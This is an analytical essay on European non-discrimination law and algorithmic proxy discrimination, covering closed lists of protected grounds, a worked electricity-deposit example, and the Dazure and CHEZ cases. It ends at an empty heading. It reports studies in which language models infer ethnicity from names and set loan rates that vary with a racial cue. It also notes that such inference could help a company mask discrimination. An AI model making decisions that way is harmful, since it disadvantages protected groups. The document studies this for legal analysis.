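# Closed lists of protected grounds and algorithmic discrimination by proxy

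## Protected grounds, closed and open lists, and how discrimination is proved

Discrimination law forbids only some kinds of unequal treatment. In much of Europe, a list of protected grounds defines which characteristics, such as sex, ethnic origin or disability, employers, shops and public bodies may not use to treat people unequally. If the list is closed, courts cannot add to it. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022) argue in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* that organisations using algorithms can easily get around a closed list, because an algorithm can sort people by proxies, which are characteristics or combinations of them that correlate with a protected ground. Victims and regulators then struggle to spot the discrimination, let alone prove it.

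Janneke Gerards is a professor of fundamental rights law at Utrecht University, and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius is a professor of computing and law at Radboud University. They write about European law and take most of their examples from private companies. The evasion they describe can be deliberate, which lawyers call masking. For example, a company that wants to reject applicants of a certain ethnicity might reject applicants from a certain postal code instead. They think evasion more often happens by accident, when a company picks a criterion because it predicts something useful and never learns whom it has disadvantaged.

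### Why laws list grounds

A legislature could require a good reason for every difference in treatment instead of listing protected grounds. There are several arguments for having a list, but they don't all support including the same grounds.

Immutability is the most intuitive criterion for choosing protected grounds, but it works badly as a test. It seems unfair to disadvantage people for something they cannot help, such as their ethnic origin. Yet music schools select on musical talent without complaint, although nobody chooses it, and anti-discrimination laws commonly protect religion even though people can in principle change it. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain the protection of religion by its connection to conscience and identity, which are so close to human dignity that the law should not expect anyone to change them. The European Court of Human Rights still considers choice.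 In a 2011 case against the United Kingdom, it treated immigration status as partly chosen, and so as easier to justify than nationality as a basis for social security rules.

Legal scholars tend to prefer arguments from stigma and vulnerability. Some characteristics have long attracted prejudice, so a decision based on them is probably irrational, and some groups have been excluded from jobs, services and politics for so long that they need extra protection. Lawyers call such grounds "suspect". But societies recognise stigma slowly and disagree about it, and people still dispute whether poor people, obese people or people with little education should be among the protected groups.

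A list also lets a private company know in advance which criteria it may use. Courts applying a general rule of equality would eventually settle this too, but only as fast as people brought the right cases. Another argument for a list is that it lets an elected legislature decide which grounds to protect, which is a political choice. *Reconsidering discrimination grounds in the data economy* (Custers, 2023) compares the constitutions of the EU member states and finds that about half protect wealth or social status. It also shows that countries have added grounds over time. Portugal added sexual orientation in 2004, Sweden in 2011 and the Netherlands in 2023. Similarly, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights (2000) names disability, age and sexual orientation, none of which appear in the European Convention on Human Rights (1950). These changes took years or decades, while a company can retrain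 a pricing model in an afternoon.

### Closed, semi-closed and open lists

The EU's equality directives, which each member state must turn into national law, have closed lists of protected grounds. The four main directives together cover six grounds: sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. All six apply at work, but only sex and racial or ethnic origin apply to the sale of goods and services (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues, 2024, *Non-discrimination law in Europe*). An online shop whose prices disadvantage older customers therefore breaks none of the four directives, but it may still break national law, because member states can add grounds and sectors.

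Britain's *Equality Act 2010* has a longer closed list of nine "protected characteristics": race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. Changes to the list depend on Parliament and ministers, and can stall. In 2013 Parliament required ministers to make caste an aspect of race, but the definition of race in force in April 2026 still does not mention it. The Act's section on direct discrimination because of a combination of two characteristics, such as sex and religion, has never come into force.

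A semi-closed list names grounds as examples and leaves room for more. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids discrimination "on any ground such as" sex, race or religion, and its list ends with "or other status". Article 21 of the EU Charter (European Union, 2016) also says "any ground such as". The Strasbourg court has accepted many additional grounds under Article 14. The Scottish Human Rights Commission's training page *Article 14* mentions disability, age, trade union affiliation and homelessness, and the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 14 of the Convention* (2025) has a separate heading for immigration status. LawEuro's *‘Other status’* (2019), which reposts a passage from the official European handbook, quotes the court's definition of the term as an "identifiable, objective, or personal characteristic" that sets people apart, which need not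 be innate. This definition is broad, but Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that the court reads "other status" in the light of the listed examples, so it's unclear whether the model of someone's car, for example, would count.

A fully open rule names no grounds. Article 20 of the Charter, for example, provides only that everyone is equal before the law. People often call semi-closed lists "open" too, but here the word means a rule without a list unless otherwise noted. As written, an open rule lets anyone challenge any distinction, including a small tax difference between owners of different cars, and critics worry about the burden on courts. Even under an open rule, courts require much stronger reasons for a distinction based on ethnicity or sex than for one based on something neutral.

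The more flexible texts have limited scope. Article 14 applies only together with another Convention right, such as the right to private life, so it gives no general right against discrimination. It also binds only states, so a person cannot sue a company under it and can only complain that the state failed to protect them from the company. An additional treaty, Protocol No. 12, extends the ban to any right set out in law, but by October 2020 only twenty states had ratified it. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and member states only when they implement EU law. According to its official explanations, reproduced by FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, Article 21 is not a "sweeping ban of discrimination". The EU's Court of Justice has sometimes applied the Charter between private parties, but a claimant would be unwise to rely on this. The argument about closed lists matters in practice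 because the laws that bind employers, insurers and shops day to day are the Equality Act and the national laws that carry out the directives, and the grounds that EU law requires those national laws to cover form a closed list.

### Direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and their exceptions

The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), usually known as the Racial Equality Directive, defines direct and indirect discrimination in terms that the other directives largely share. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on a protected ground. An employer who announces that he will not hire people of a certain ethnic origin discriminates directly. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification.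 For example, a company that forbids all staff to cover their heads particularly disadvantages employees who wear a headscarf or turban for religious reasons. The company's intentions don't matter. American law has a similar but not identical concept, disparate impact.

Direct and indirect discrimination differ most in the exceptions they allow. The Racial Equality Directive has a closed list of exceptions for direct discrimination. One covers jobs for which a characteristic related to ethnic origin is a genuine and decisive requirement, and another covers measures that make up for past disadvantage. An employer who can't rely on a listed exception loses, however good his business reasons. The exception for indirect discrimination is open, so any legitimate aim will do if the means are appropriate and necessary. Age is a special case, because both EU employment law and the Equality Act allow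 a general justification even for direct discrimination.

| Text | List of grounds | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| EU Charter, Article 20 | Open | Open |
| EU Charter, Article 21; European Convention, Article 14 | Semi-closed | Open |
| EU directives, direct discrimination | Closed | Closed |
| EU directives, direct age discrimination at work | Closed | Semi-closed: a general justification plus listed examples |
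| EU directives, indirect discrimination | Closed | Open |
| Equality Act, direct discrimination | Closed | Closed, except for age |
| Equality Act, indirect discrimination | Closed | Open |

This arrangement rewards anyone who can get a case treated as indirect rather than direct discrimination. An employer who wants no visibly religious staff does better to write a dress code about hygiene or a neutral image than to mention religion. Public bodies have done the same. When the Dutch blood service excluded sexually active gay men as donors because of the risk of HIV, Dutch law had no exception for public health. The country's Equal Treatment Commission decided that the rule was based on sexual behaviour rather than orientation, classed it as indirect discrimination, and could then accept the health argument. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite this case as evidence of how rigid closed systems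 are, but the rigidity here comes from the closed list of exceptions, since sexual orientation was already on the list of grounds.

### How a claim of indirect discrimination proceeds

Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues illustrate the steps with a Dutch insurance case from 2014, although it involved no AI system. Dazure, which sold life insurance online, wanted to charge poorer customers more because richer people live longer on average. It used the average income in a customer's postcode as its measure. In the Netherlands, low income correlates with an immigrant background. Dazure asked the national equality body whether this pricing was allowed.

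The equality body found no direct discrimination because Dazure asked customers for their postcode, not their ethnicity. It treated the postcode as an apparently neutral criterion, which the Court of Justice describes as one that relies on factors "different from and not equivalent to the protected characteristic". This description leaves some room for argument about proxies that track a group very closely.

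The next step is to show a particular disadvantage, which requires comparing groups. The equality body accepted that postcode and low income correlate with being non-white in the Netherlands, and that non-white customers would therefore pay more on average. In Britain the claimant must also show that the rule puts her personally at that disadvantage. Since January 2024 the Equality Act has allowed claims by people who lack the characteristic but suffer substantively the same disadvantage as those who have it. A white resident of a postcode where an insurer charges more might be able to use that provision.

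In an ordinary lawsuit the claimant has to establish all this well enough to make a prima facie case. She must show facts from which a court may presume discrimination, but does not have to prove it outright. The Racial Equality Directive leaves the assessment of those facts to national rules and expressly allows those rules to admit statistics. Dazure's customers never faced this step, because the insurer disclosed its own formula. A customer who sees only her own premium has much less evidence. Custers gives the example of Princeton Review, an American tutoring company that set online prices by location. Customers with an Asian background were almost twice as likely as others to get a higher price, but no single customer could have seen that from her own price, and journalists had to uncover it. The Court of Justice held in *Meister* that non-discrimination law gives possible victims no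 general right to such information, so a claimant cannot simply demand the figures.

If the claimant makes a prima facie case, the burden of proof shifts, and the defendant must prove that it did not breach the principle of equal treatment. The defendant can dispute the disadvantage or offer an objective justification. EU law does not require the burden to shift in criminal proceedings, or where the court itself investigates the facts.

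Dazure's justification succeeded. The equality body accepted that selling cheap insurance with little paperwork was a legitimate aim. It consulted two academics, specialists in insurance pricing and health economics, who confirmed that income predicts life expectancy well, so it found the postcode an appropriate means. It also found the postcode necessary, because the disadvantage was proportionate to the aim and no equally practical alternative avoided the indirect effect on ethnic groups. Using the postcode was therefore lawful, although everybody involved knew it was a proxy for income. Customers could not bring a claim for being treated worse because they were poor, since Dutch equal treatment law does not list income. Their complaint would be about unfair differentiation, meaning unequal treatment that seems unfair but does not harm a group defined by a protected ground.

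### The objection from indirect discrimination

The obvious reply to Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius is that the law already deals with proxies. A closed list limits which groups can complain, but a listed group can challenge any criterion that puts it at a particular disadvantage, including a postcode, a car, a browser or some combination of these. The company is equally liable whether or not it intended the disadvantage.

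Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) had already concluded, in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, that the ban on indirect discrimination covers many of the discriminatory effects of AI, but he had doubts about using it. He argued that the test of justification is so open-ended that nobody can be sure beforehand how a case will come out. The discrimination can also stay hidden. For example, when a bank's website turns down a loan application, the customer learns neither the reason nor whether the system turns down women more often than men. In their joint article, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius likewise accept that the ban on indirect discrimination helps victims, but argue that even a prima facie case can be burdensome to prove.

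That answer is weaker than it looks as an argument against closed lists in particular, because the customer refused a loan would know no more about the bank's criterion under an open list. The semi-closed list they prefer could spare her from having to show a statistical link between the criterion and a listed group, but she would still have to find out which criterion the bank had used, and the bank could still try to justify it. The closed list is clearly to blame only where no listed group is disadvantaged, as with Dazure's poorer customers when they are considered only as poor. How far the claim holds depends on whether real claimants got stuck on finding the criterion, linking it to a protected group, answering the defendant's justification, or the list itself.

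## An electricity deposit set by car, postal code and year of birth

To show how a company can disadvantage an ethnic group without using ethnicity, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius invent an electricity company that finds a risky group of customers in five years of payment records. These customers drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postal code and were born between 1981 and 1987. Of them, 5% disappeared and left debts averaging €1,000. The company therefore asks everyone in the group for a €1,000 deposit before signing a new contract. Other people in the area, who have never left it with a bad debt, pay €100.

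The company does not know that 90% of the group is dark-skinned or that 95% of the others are white. Some electricity companies ask for deposits, but the group and the percentages are made up.

### Who pays the higher deposit

The example gives percentages but no headcounts, so suppose that the area has 10,000 customers, 1,000 in the group and 9,000 outside it, and that each is either dark-skinned or white.

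| | Dark-skinned | White | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the group (€1,000 deposit) | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Outside the group (€100 deposit) | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Share paying €1,000 | 67% | 1.2% | 10% |
| Average deposit | €700 | €110 | €190 |

On these numbers a dark-skinned customer is about 58 times as likely as a white customer to face the higher deposit.

The 90% is the share of the group that is dark-skinned, and the 67% is the share of dark-skinned customers who are in the group. A claim of indirect discrimination depends more on the second share, which can be small even when the first is large. If only 135 of the 1,350 dark-skinned customers were in the group, along with 15 white customers, the group would still be 90% dark-skinned, but the average deposit would be €190 for dark-skinned customers and €102 for white ones. A small group like this is probably more realistic,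 because few people share a car model, a postal code and a seven-year span of birth years. A real pricing model would sort customers into many small groups, and the disadvantage to dark-skinned customers would be the sum of small effects across those groups.

The size of the deposit is also open to question. If 5% of the group's 1,000 members leave debts of €1,000, the expected loss over five years is €50,000, or €50 per member, while the company would hold €1 million in deposits from the group. Of the members who pay, 950 would never have left a debt, and if the debtors are spread evenly across the group, 855 of those 950 are dark-skinned.

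The company can reasonably answer that customers who pay their bills get the deposit back, unlike a fee, and that a €50 deposit would cover only a twentieth of the debt when someone disappears. But a court could then ask about alternatives. A charge of €10 a year would cover the same losses on average, and prepayment would stop debts from building up. The company could also look at each customer's own payment history.

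It is hard to predict what a court would decide. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2026) suggests in *Equality, artificial intelligence, algorithms and automated decisions*, a set of slides for an EU law course, that a judge would probably accept profit as a legitimate aim for charging people different prices. Whether the price difference is proportionate would depend on its size and on whether the product is more like supermarket goods or caviar. Electricity is clearly more like supermarket goods, and a tenfold difference in deposits is large.

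### How three weak clues combine

None of the three criteria needs to say much about ethnicity by itself. In the illustrative area, 13.5% of customers are dark-skinned. Suppose that the car is 3 times as common among dark-skinned customers as among white ones, that the postal code is 4.8 times as common, and that the birth years are 4 times as common. (The area has to contain several postal codes, or the postal code would tell us nothing.)

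The calculation is easiest with odds. With 1,350 dark-skinned customers and 8,650 white ones, the odds that a random customer is dark-skinned are about 0.156 to 1. Learning that a customer drives the car triples those odds to 0.47 to 1, a probability of 32%. The other clues work the same way.

| What is known about the customer | Odds multiplied by | Probability of being dark-skinned |
|---|---|---|
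| Nothing | 1 | 13.5% |
| Drives the car | 3 | 32% |
| Lives in the postal code | 4.8 | 43% |
| Born 1981 to 1987 | 4 | 38% |
| All three | 57.6 | 90% |

Given any one of the three clues (car, postal code or year of birth), the customer is still more likely to be white, but given all three, the odds are about 9 to 1 that the customer is dark-skinned.

Multiplying the three numbers assumes that the clues are independent within each ethnic group, so that among dark-skinned customers, for example, someone's car is unrelated to their age. This is rarely quite true, because people of similar ages and incomes tend to buy similar cars and live in similar places. Real clues therefore partly overlap, and their combined effect is usually smaller than the product. But a real model may have hundreds of inputs rather than three.

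Lenders could use the same arithmetic to look for proxies. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test that flags an input if some range of its values multiplies the odds of belonging to a protected group by more than a set threshold. Sharma, who works for the American lending company Upstart, uses a threshold of 19 in most of the examples. The car, the postal code and the birth years each fall well below that, so the test would flag none of them, although together they multiply the odds by 57.6. A threshold of 3 would catch all three, but presumably many ordinary inputs too. Legal scholars distinguish simple proxies, which are single inputs, from complex proxies, which are combinations, and Sharma's test is for simple ones.

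A common but cruder check, which measures how strongly each input correlates with ethnicity overall, can miss even a single input that acts as a proxy. Sharma built an artificial input with one range of values in which about 91% of people belonged to the protected group, compared with 20% of the whole population, yet the correlation between the input and group membership was only 0.02. Year of birth could behave like this, because people born from 1981 to 1987 are in the middle of the age range. An analyst who checked whether dark-skinned customers were older or younger on average might find no difference.

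### Why deleting the ethnicity column does not help

A model trained only to predict debt can pick out the group even if no one designed it to and the calculation doesn't use ethnicity. A decision tree, one of the simplest kinds of model, tries many ways of splitting customers by the recorded data and keeps the split that best separates those who left debts from those who did not. It then splits the resulting groups again, perhaps by car first, then by postal code, then by year of birth.

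The model selects a mostly dark-skinned group because, in the example, the debts are concentrated in that group. One of many possible reasons is that employers in the area have turned dark-skinned applicants away for years, so that they earn less. A low income makes it harder to pay bills and affects which car people buy and where they live. A model that is good at finding people who can't pay would then select many dark-skinned people.

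The deposit rule uses only the columns for car, postal code and year of birth, so if the company also had a column for ethnicity, deleting it would not change the rule. The three columns already contain most of the information that an ethnicity column would. Someone who guessed that everybody in the group was dark-skinned and everybody else was white would be right about 9,450 of the 10,000 customers. Zuiderveen Borgesius calls this "redundant encodings", a term borrowed from the American scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst.

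Deletion works better when a person has written the discrimination into the program. In the 1980s, a British medical school used a program that imitated its staff's past choices of students, and the programmer gave women and non-white applicants negative weights. Anyone who read the program could find and remove those weights, although the other criteria might still have carried some of the bias.

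The electricity company could delete the postal code as well, but 65% of the people who share the car and the birth years would still be dark-skinned. Each deletion also makes the predictions worse. Barocas and Selbst concluded that the only way to avoid systematically disadvantaging protected groups was to make all decisions less accurate. This may be too pessimistic. Sharma tested an alternative on Californian census data, with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Having no high-school diploma was a proxy for one of the census's racial categories. Sharma adjusted the education data instead of deleting it, and in one version this removed most of the racial information and kept about three-quarters of the gain in accuracy that education provided. But the adjustment has to be trained on data about race, or on estimates of it, so a company that has deleted the column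 would first have to obtain one or the other.

A model does not always reconstruct the missing column in full. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lender whose model did not use race or gender. The researchers could not see the lender's own risk scores, so they trained a similar model on the same inputs. It underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. These errors disappeared when the researchers added estimates of race and gender, which suggests that the other inputs had not fully stood in for them. Leaving out race seems to have helped Black borrowers here, and leaving out gender seems to have hurt women. Deleting a column can therefore change the outcome, but the company can't know in advance whom the change will help.

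### Evidence from cars, addresses and names

Cars can help predict ethnicity, at least for neighbourhoods. Gebru, Krause and colleagues (2017), in *Using Deep Learning and Google Street View to Estimate the Demographic Makeup*, analysed 50 million street images from 200 American cities, mostly taken in 2013. Their software found 22 million cars and sorted them into 2,657 categories by make, model and year. They then used census data from some counties to learn which cars were associated with which demographic groups, and predicted the demographic makeup of the rest.

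The predictions were good for whole cities, with a correlation between the predicted and actual share of residents of 0.81 for Black residents and 0.87 for Asian residents, where 1 would be perfect. Hondas and Toyotas were the strongest signs of an Asian neighbourhood, while Buicks, Chryslers and Oldsmobiles were associated with Black neighbourhoods. Among Seattle's postal (zip) codes, the correlation for Black residents was lower, at 0.58. Gebru and colleagues did not try to guess the ethnicity of individual drivers, and a pattern across neighbourhoods can be much weaker for individuals. Their study supports treating a car as a useful clue, but it does not support any particular number, such as the 3 used above.

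Princeton Review's tutoring prices show that a crude price map with a few large regions can produce an ethnic disparity without any learning algorithm. ProPublica, an American news organisation, found in 2015 that the same online course cost between $6,600 and $8,400 depending on the customer's zip code. Asians made up 4.9% of the American population but more than 8% of the population in the areas with higher prices. Income did not explain all of this. In one zip code in Flushing, New York, customers were charged the highest price, although 70.5% of residents were Asian and incomes were lower than in most areas. The company replied that it charged the same price everywhere in New York City and that its prices followed those of local tutors. That is plausible, and ProPublica called the effect unintended.

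More recent studies look at individuals. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested language models, without special training, on the names and counties of American voters who had stated their own race. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly among four racial categories for about 84% of voters in Florida, compared with 68% for the standard statistical method, which combines surnames with local census data. Gemini also recognised 82% of the Black voters, while the standard method recognised 49%. Gemini's accuracy fell by only one percentage point without the county, so most of the information came from the names. An electricity company knows every customer's name and address, so it could make the same guesses at little cost.

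*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tested whether language models use such information in a decision by asking them to set interest rates for invented loan applicants. The university an applicant had attended served as an indirect cue to race. The rates differed by university, and the cue activated the same internal layers of the models as an explicit statement of race. This suggests that the models used race, but a university also indicates a person's likely income and religion, and the same layers may well process those too.

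*Private Again* (2026) argues that proxy discrimination would collapse if AI agents shopped for people without revealing where those people live or what they have bought before. That might work for a tutoring course, but not for electricity, because the company has to know where the meter is.

### Masking and accident

The company in the example started from unpaid debts and never looked at ethnicity. A company that wanted fewer dark-skinned customers could arrive at the same rule by searching its data for a harmless-looking combination that tracks ethnicity, then demanding a deposit that many dark-skinned customers can't afford. This is called masking, and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, classes it as a type of algorithmic red-lining, after the old American practice of refusing loans in Black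 neighbourhoods.

Google's advertising system probably discriminated by accident. In 2013 the researcher Latanya Sweeney found that searches for names common among African Americans brought up more advertisements suggesting that the person had an arrest record than searches for names common among white people. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius presume that the system learned from users' clicks on advertisements and so picked up their bias.

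An outsider can't tell masking from accident, because the customer gets the same demand for a €1,000 deposit and the criteria may be identical. The difference is in the company's records, such as what its analysts searched for and whether they had data on ethnicity. Masking used to require such data, or at least a good knowledge of the area. Now a company could use a language model to estimate its customers' ethnicity from their names, use the estimates to find a proxy, and then delete them.

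The company's intention could affect whether a court treats the rule as direct discrimination, but the ban on indirect discrimination applies either way. Intention is harder to judge if the company introduces the deposit without meaning to discriminate, learns from a complaint whom it affects, and keeps it.

### Proving the first version

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius claim that closed lists are easy to circumvent. Here, the company avoids the strict ban on direct discrimination, unless a court decides that the group corresponds so closely to an ethnic group that the two amount to the same thing. The deposit is still subject to the less strict ban on indirect discrimination, because the Racial Equality Directive covers services such as electricity supply, but in practice the company may also avoid being found out.

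With the illustrative numbers, two-thirds of dark-skinned customers pay €1,000 and almost no white customers do, so neighbours who compare their deposits will soon see a pattern. But in the variant where only 135 dark-skinned customers are in the group, just one in ten of them pays the higher deposit, so a customer could ask several dark-skinned neighbours and find that all of them had paid €100. The company may not notice the pattern either, since it has no data on ethnicity.

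A regulator with access to the prices would have an easier time, but the statistics would still be difficult. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) reanalysed data that ProPublica published in 2017. The data were quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois for one imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with a clean record, in 923 zip codes. The insurers charged $34 to $158 a year more in areas where most residents were not white than in white areas with similar average claims.

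The researchers then tested whether the insurers' main measure of local risk was a proxy for ethnicity. The test estimates how strongly price depends on risk, with and without information about ethnicity. If the estimate changes, risk was partly standing in for ethnicity. The usual version of the test flagged none of the 34 insurers. Huang and Hooker argue that it greatly overstates the uncertainty because it treats the two estimates as if they came from separate samples, although both use the same price list. Their corrected version found a statistically significant change for all 34 insurers, and a change larger than 10% for 16 of them. The insurance industry has disputed the underlying data, because average claims in an area are an imperfect measure of each insurer's own risk. The researchers offer their results as an illustration rather than a verdict on any company. Even so, it is worrying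 that the choice of test could change the number of insurers flagged from zero to 16.

Neither version of this test would flag the electricity company's deposit. Membership of the group completely determines the deposit, so adding ethnicity to the calculation would change nothing. Sharma's approach would flag it if applied to the whole combination, because the result depends only on whether the group reveals ethnicity. Under the first test, a proxy is an input that predicts debt, or affects the price, because it stands in for ethnicity, whereas under Sharma's any input that reveals ethnicity is a proxy. EU law doesn't require the claimant to choose between these definitions, because whether the group is a sensible measure of risk becomes part of the company's justification.

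Auditors often have to guess people's ethnicity too. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) notes that American lenders are generally not allowed to collect applicants' race for loans other than mortgages. Errors in the guesses can bias the measured gap between groups. Language models may help, since *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) found that all seven models it tested estimated racial gaps more accurately than the standard method. The technology that makes masking easier could also help regulators detect it, provided that they can get the company's data. However, *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that if one test cannot recover a characteristic from a model's inputs, another might.

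### The same deposit without a protected group

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius then change the example so that the group has the same mix of ethnicities, sexes and ages as the whole country, while the criteria, the debts and the €1,000 deposit stay the same. Being in the group now does not correlate with any protected ground. They admit that this version is far-fetched and use it only to separate two problems.

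People who were all born between 1981 and 1987 can't have the same mix of ages as the country, so that detail of the example must be wrong. Year of birth is also a direct measure of age. The EU directives cover age only at work, so this makes no difference under them, but a British customer could complain of age discrimination, and the company would have to justify the deposit. The example would work better if the third criterion were something like the customer's web browser.

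The deposit might still be unfair. If the people in the group are mostly poor, those who can least afford it have to pay €1,000 while richer customers pay €100. The office retailer Staples similarly appeared to charge less online to customers who lived near a rival's shop, and people in poorer areas saw higher prices as a result, according to ProPublica. Customers may also object to criteria that seem irrelevant, as when Dutch car insurers charged more for certain house numbers.

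A third complaint is that the prediction is wrong for most individuals. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a customer called Alice who has never missed a payment but has to pay the large deposit because she shares a car model and a postal code with people who have missed payments. This complaint is a less persuasive reason for new law, because any prediction about a group is wrong for some of its members, and insurance and lending could hardly work without such predictions. It is stronger here because the prediction is wrong for 95% of the group and the company could have looked at Alice's own record.

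In practice the two versions overlap, because poverty often goes together with ethnicity, as it did in the Dazure case. A customer whose real complaint is about poverty would have to argue about ethnicity instead, and in an area where the two aren't correlated she would have no claim. In April 2026, Zuiderveen Borgesius still listed the lack of protection for poor people among the law's weak points.

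There are therefore two gaps. In the first version, the law covers the harm, but the customer may never find out about it or be able to prove it. In the second, she could still lose even with the company's entire database, because the deposit is unfair differentiation that involves no listed ground. A semi-closed list could help with the second gap. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that Article 14 of the European Convention and Article 21 of the EU Charter already mention property and social origin, which courts could use as a starting point for protecting people on low incomes. If ordinary consumer law had a similar list, Alice could ask a court whether a €1,000 deposit is a reasonable response to an expected loss of €50.

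## When European courts treat a proxy as ethnic origin

Suppose a dark-skinned customer sues the electricity company over its €1,000 deposit, and the company can prove every figure about unpaid debts. Those figures are the core of its defence against a claim of indirect discrimination, but they are useless against a claim of direct discrimination, because none of the Racial Equality Directive's few exceptions covers an electricity deposit. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether a court treats the combination of car, postal code and year of birth as equivalent to ethnic origin.

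A claimant has two ways to argue that a court should treat a criterion as ethnic origin. She can say that the criterion is inseparable from ethnic origin, whatever the company intended, or that the company chose it because of ethnic origin, even if the two are only loosely connected.

### Pregnancy and other inseparable criteria

Pregnancy is the model case of an inseparable criterion. In 1990 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided the case of Elisabeth Dekker, whom a Dutch youth training centre had considered the best candidate for an instructor's job but turned down because she was pregnant. The centre did so because its insurer would not reimburse her benefits during her leave. The Court held that only women can be refused a job because of pregnancy, so the refusal was direct sex discrimination and the cost was no defence. It didn't matter that all the other candidates were women.

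Courts have treated some other criteria in the same way, as *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) explains. Where same-sex couples cannot marry, marriage is inseparable from sexual orientation, so a credit-scoring model that rewards married applicants discriminates directly against gay applicants. In the British case James v Eastleigh, a council gave people above the state pension age free entry to its swimming pool. The council's rule mentioned only the pension age, but the law set that age at 60 for women and 65 for men, so a man of 62 had to pay and a woman of 62 did not.

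British courts require an exact correspondence between the criterion and the protected ground. This means that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic, but the criterion need not disadvantage everyone who has it. For example, a criterion that disadvantages only pregnant women, or only men aged 60 to 64, can correspond exactly to sex.

This is different from statistical accuracy. In a company with 500 men and 500 women, 20 of whom are pregnant, someone who guessed that only the pregnant employees were women would be right about just 520 of the 1,000. The same kind of guess based on the deposit group was right about 9,450 of 10,000 customers. Pregnancy is inseparable from sex even though it misses most women. The deposit group is a more accurate predictor, but it includes white people and so does not correspond exactly to ethnic origin.

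### The electricity meters in Dupnitsa

The facts of the CJEU's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015) are close to the electricity example. Anelia Nikolova ran a grocer's shop in a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. In 1999 and 2000, the electricity company CHEZ put all the meters in the district on concrete pylons, six to seven metres above the ground. In other districts, it put them at 1.70 metres, usually on the customer's wall. Nikolova suspected that CHEZ was overcharging her, but she could not read her meter to check. She could either ask the company to send a vehicle with a lifting platform or pay for a second meter indoors.

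CHEZ said it wanted to stop people from tampering with meters and connecting to the network illegally. Nikolova is not Roma, but the Court held that she could still complain. The directive forbids unfavourable treatment on the ground of ethnic origin, and it also protects people who suffer that treatment alongside the targeted group.

The Court did not ask whether living in the district was inseparable from being Roma. It asked why CHEZ had chosen the district. If CHEZ introduced or kept the high meters for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents, this was direct discrimination, even though other people lived there too. A court in Sofia had to decide whether that was so, but the CJEU pointed to evidence that could support a presumption of direct discrimination:

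- CHEZ did not dispute that it used high meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma.
- In other cases, according to the Bulgarian equality commission, it had asserted that mainly Roma people damaged meters and made illegal connections.
- It had offered no proof of the tampering, which it called common knowledge, although the Sofia court had asked for some.
- It treated all residents as potential offenders, including those whose meters nobody had touched.

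If the Sofia court accepted the presumption, CHEZ would have to prove that the ethnic make-up of the districts had played no part.

CHEZ also wanted the Court to compare the district only with other districts where tampering was equally common. According to Cox (2015), a lawyer who represented Nikolova, the Court rejected this attempt to narrow the comparison. It compared the residents with all the company's customers in the urban area. This matters for algorithms because a company that sets deposits by risk score could always say that it treats customers with the same score alike. If courts compared only customers with the same score, they would by definition find no disadvantage.

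Even if ethnicity was not the reason, CHEZ would need an objective justification. The Court accepted that preventing fraud and accidents was a legitimate aim and that high meters probably helped. But CHEZ would have to prove that the tampering had happened and was still a serious risk. The equality commission said that other suppliers had returned their meters to a normal height and found other ways to prevent tampering. The Court strongly hinted that the practice would fail anyway, because it stigmatised a whole district and kept people from checking their electricity use. Before the Sofia court ruled, the company agreed with a Bulgarian legal organisation to move the meters to an acceptable height, according to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*.

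Using a postal code in a pricing model to set a higher deposit resembles CHEZ's decision to mount meters high up in one district. If the company's analysts picked the postal code because they thought the ethnic group living there didn't pay its bills, the higher deposit would be direct discrimination, and the white residents could sue as well. If a model picked it because of recorded debts, a claimant would find it much harder to show that ethnic origin determined the decision. The company would also have a better defence against a claim of indirect discrimination than CHEZ had, because it could produce five years of payment records, whereas CHEZ appealed to common knowledge.

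The Court's formula also covers practices that a company keeps for reasons relating to ethnic origin. If the company learns whom its deposit requirement affects and keeps it anyway, a judge would probably treat that as evidence about its reasons, but not as decisive, because a company can know about an effect without acting because of it.

Bulgarian law also lists "personal situation" as a protected ground, and in 2012 the Bulgarian equality commission had held on that ground that CHEZ discriminated directly against Nikolova because of where her shop was. This approach doesn't require anyone to connect the district with Roma origin. The Sofia court returned the dispute to ethnic origin, the ground that the directive covers.

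### A car loan for a customer born in Bosnia

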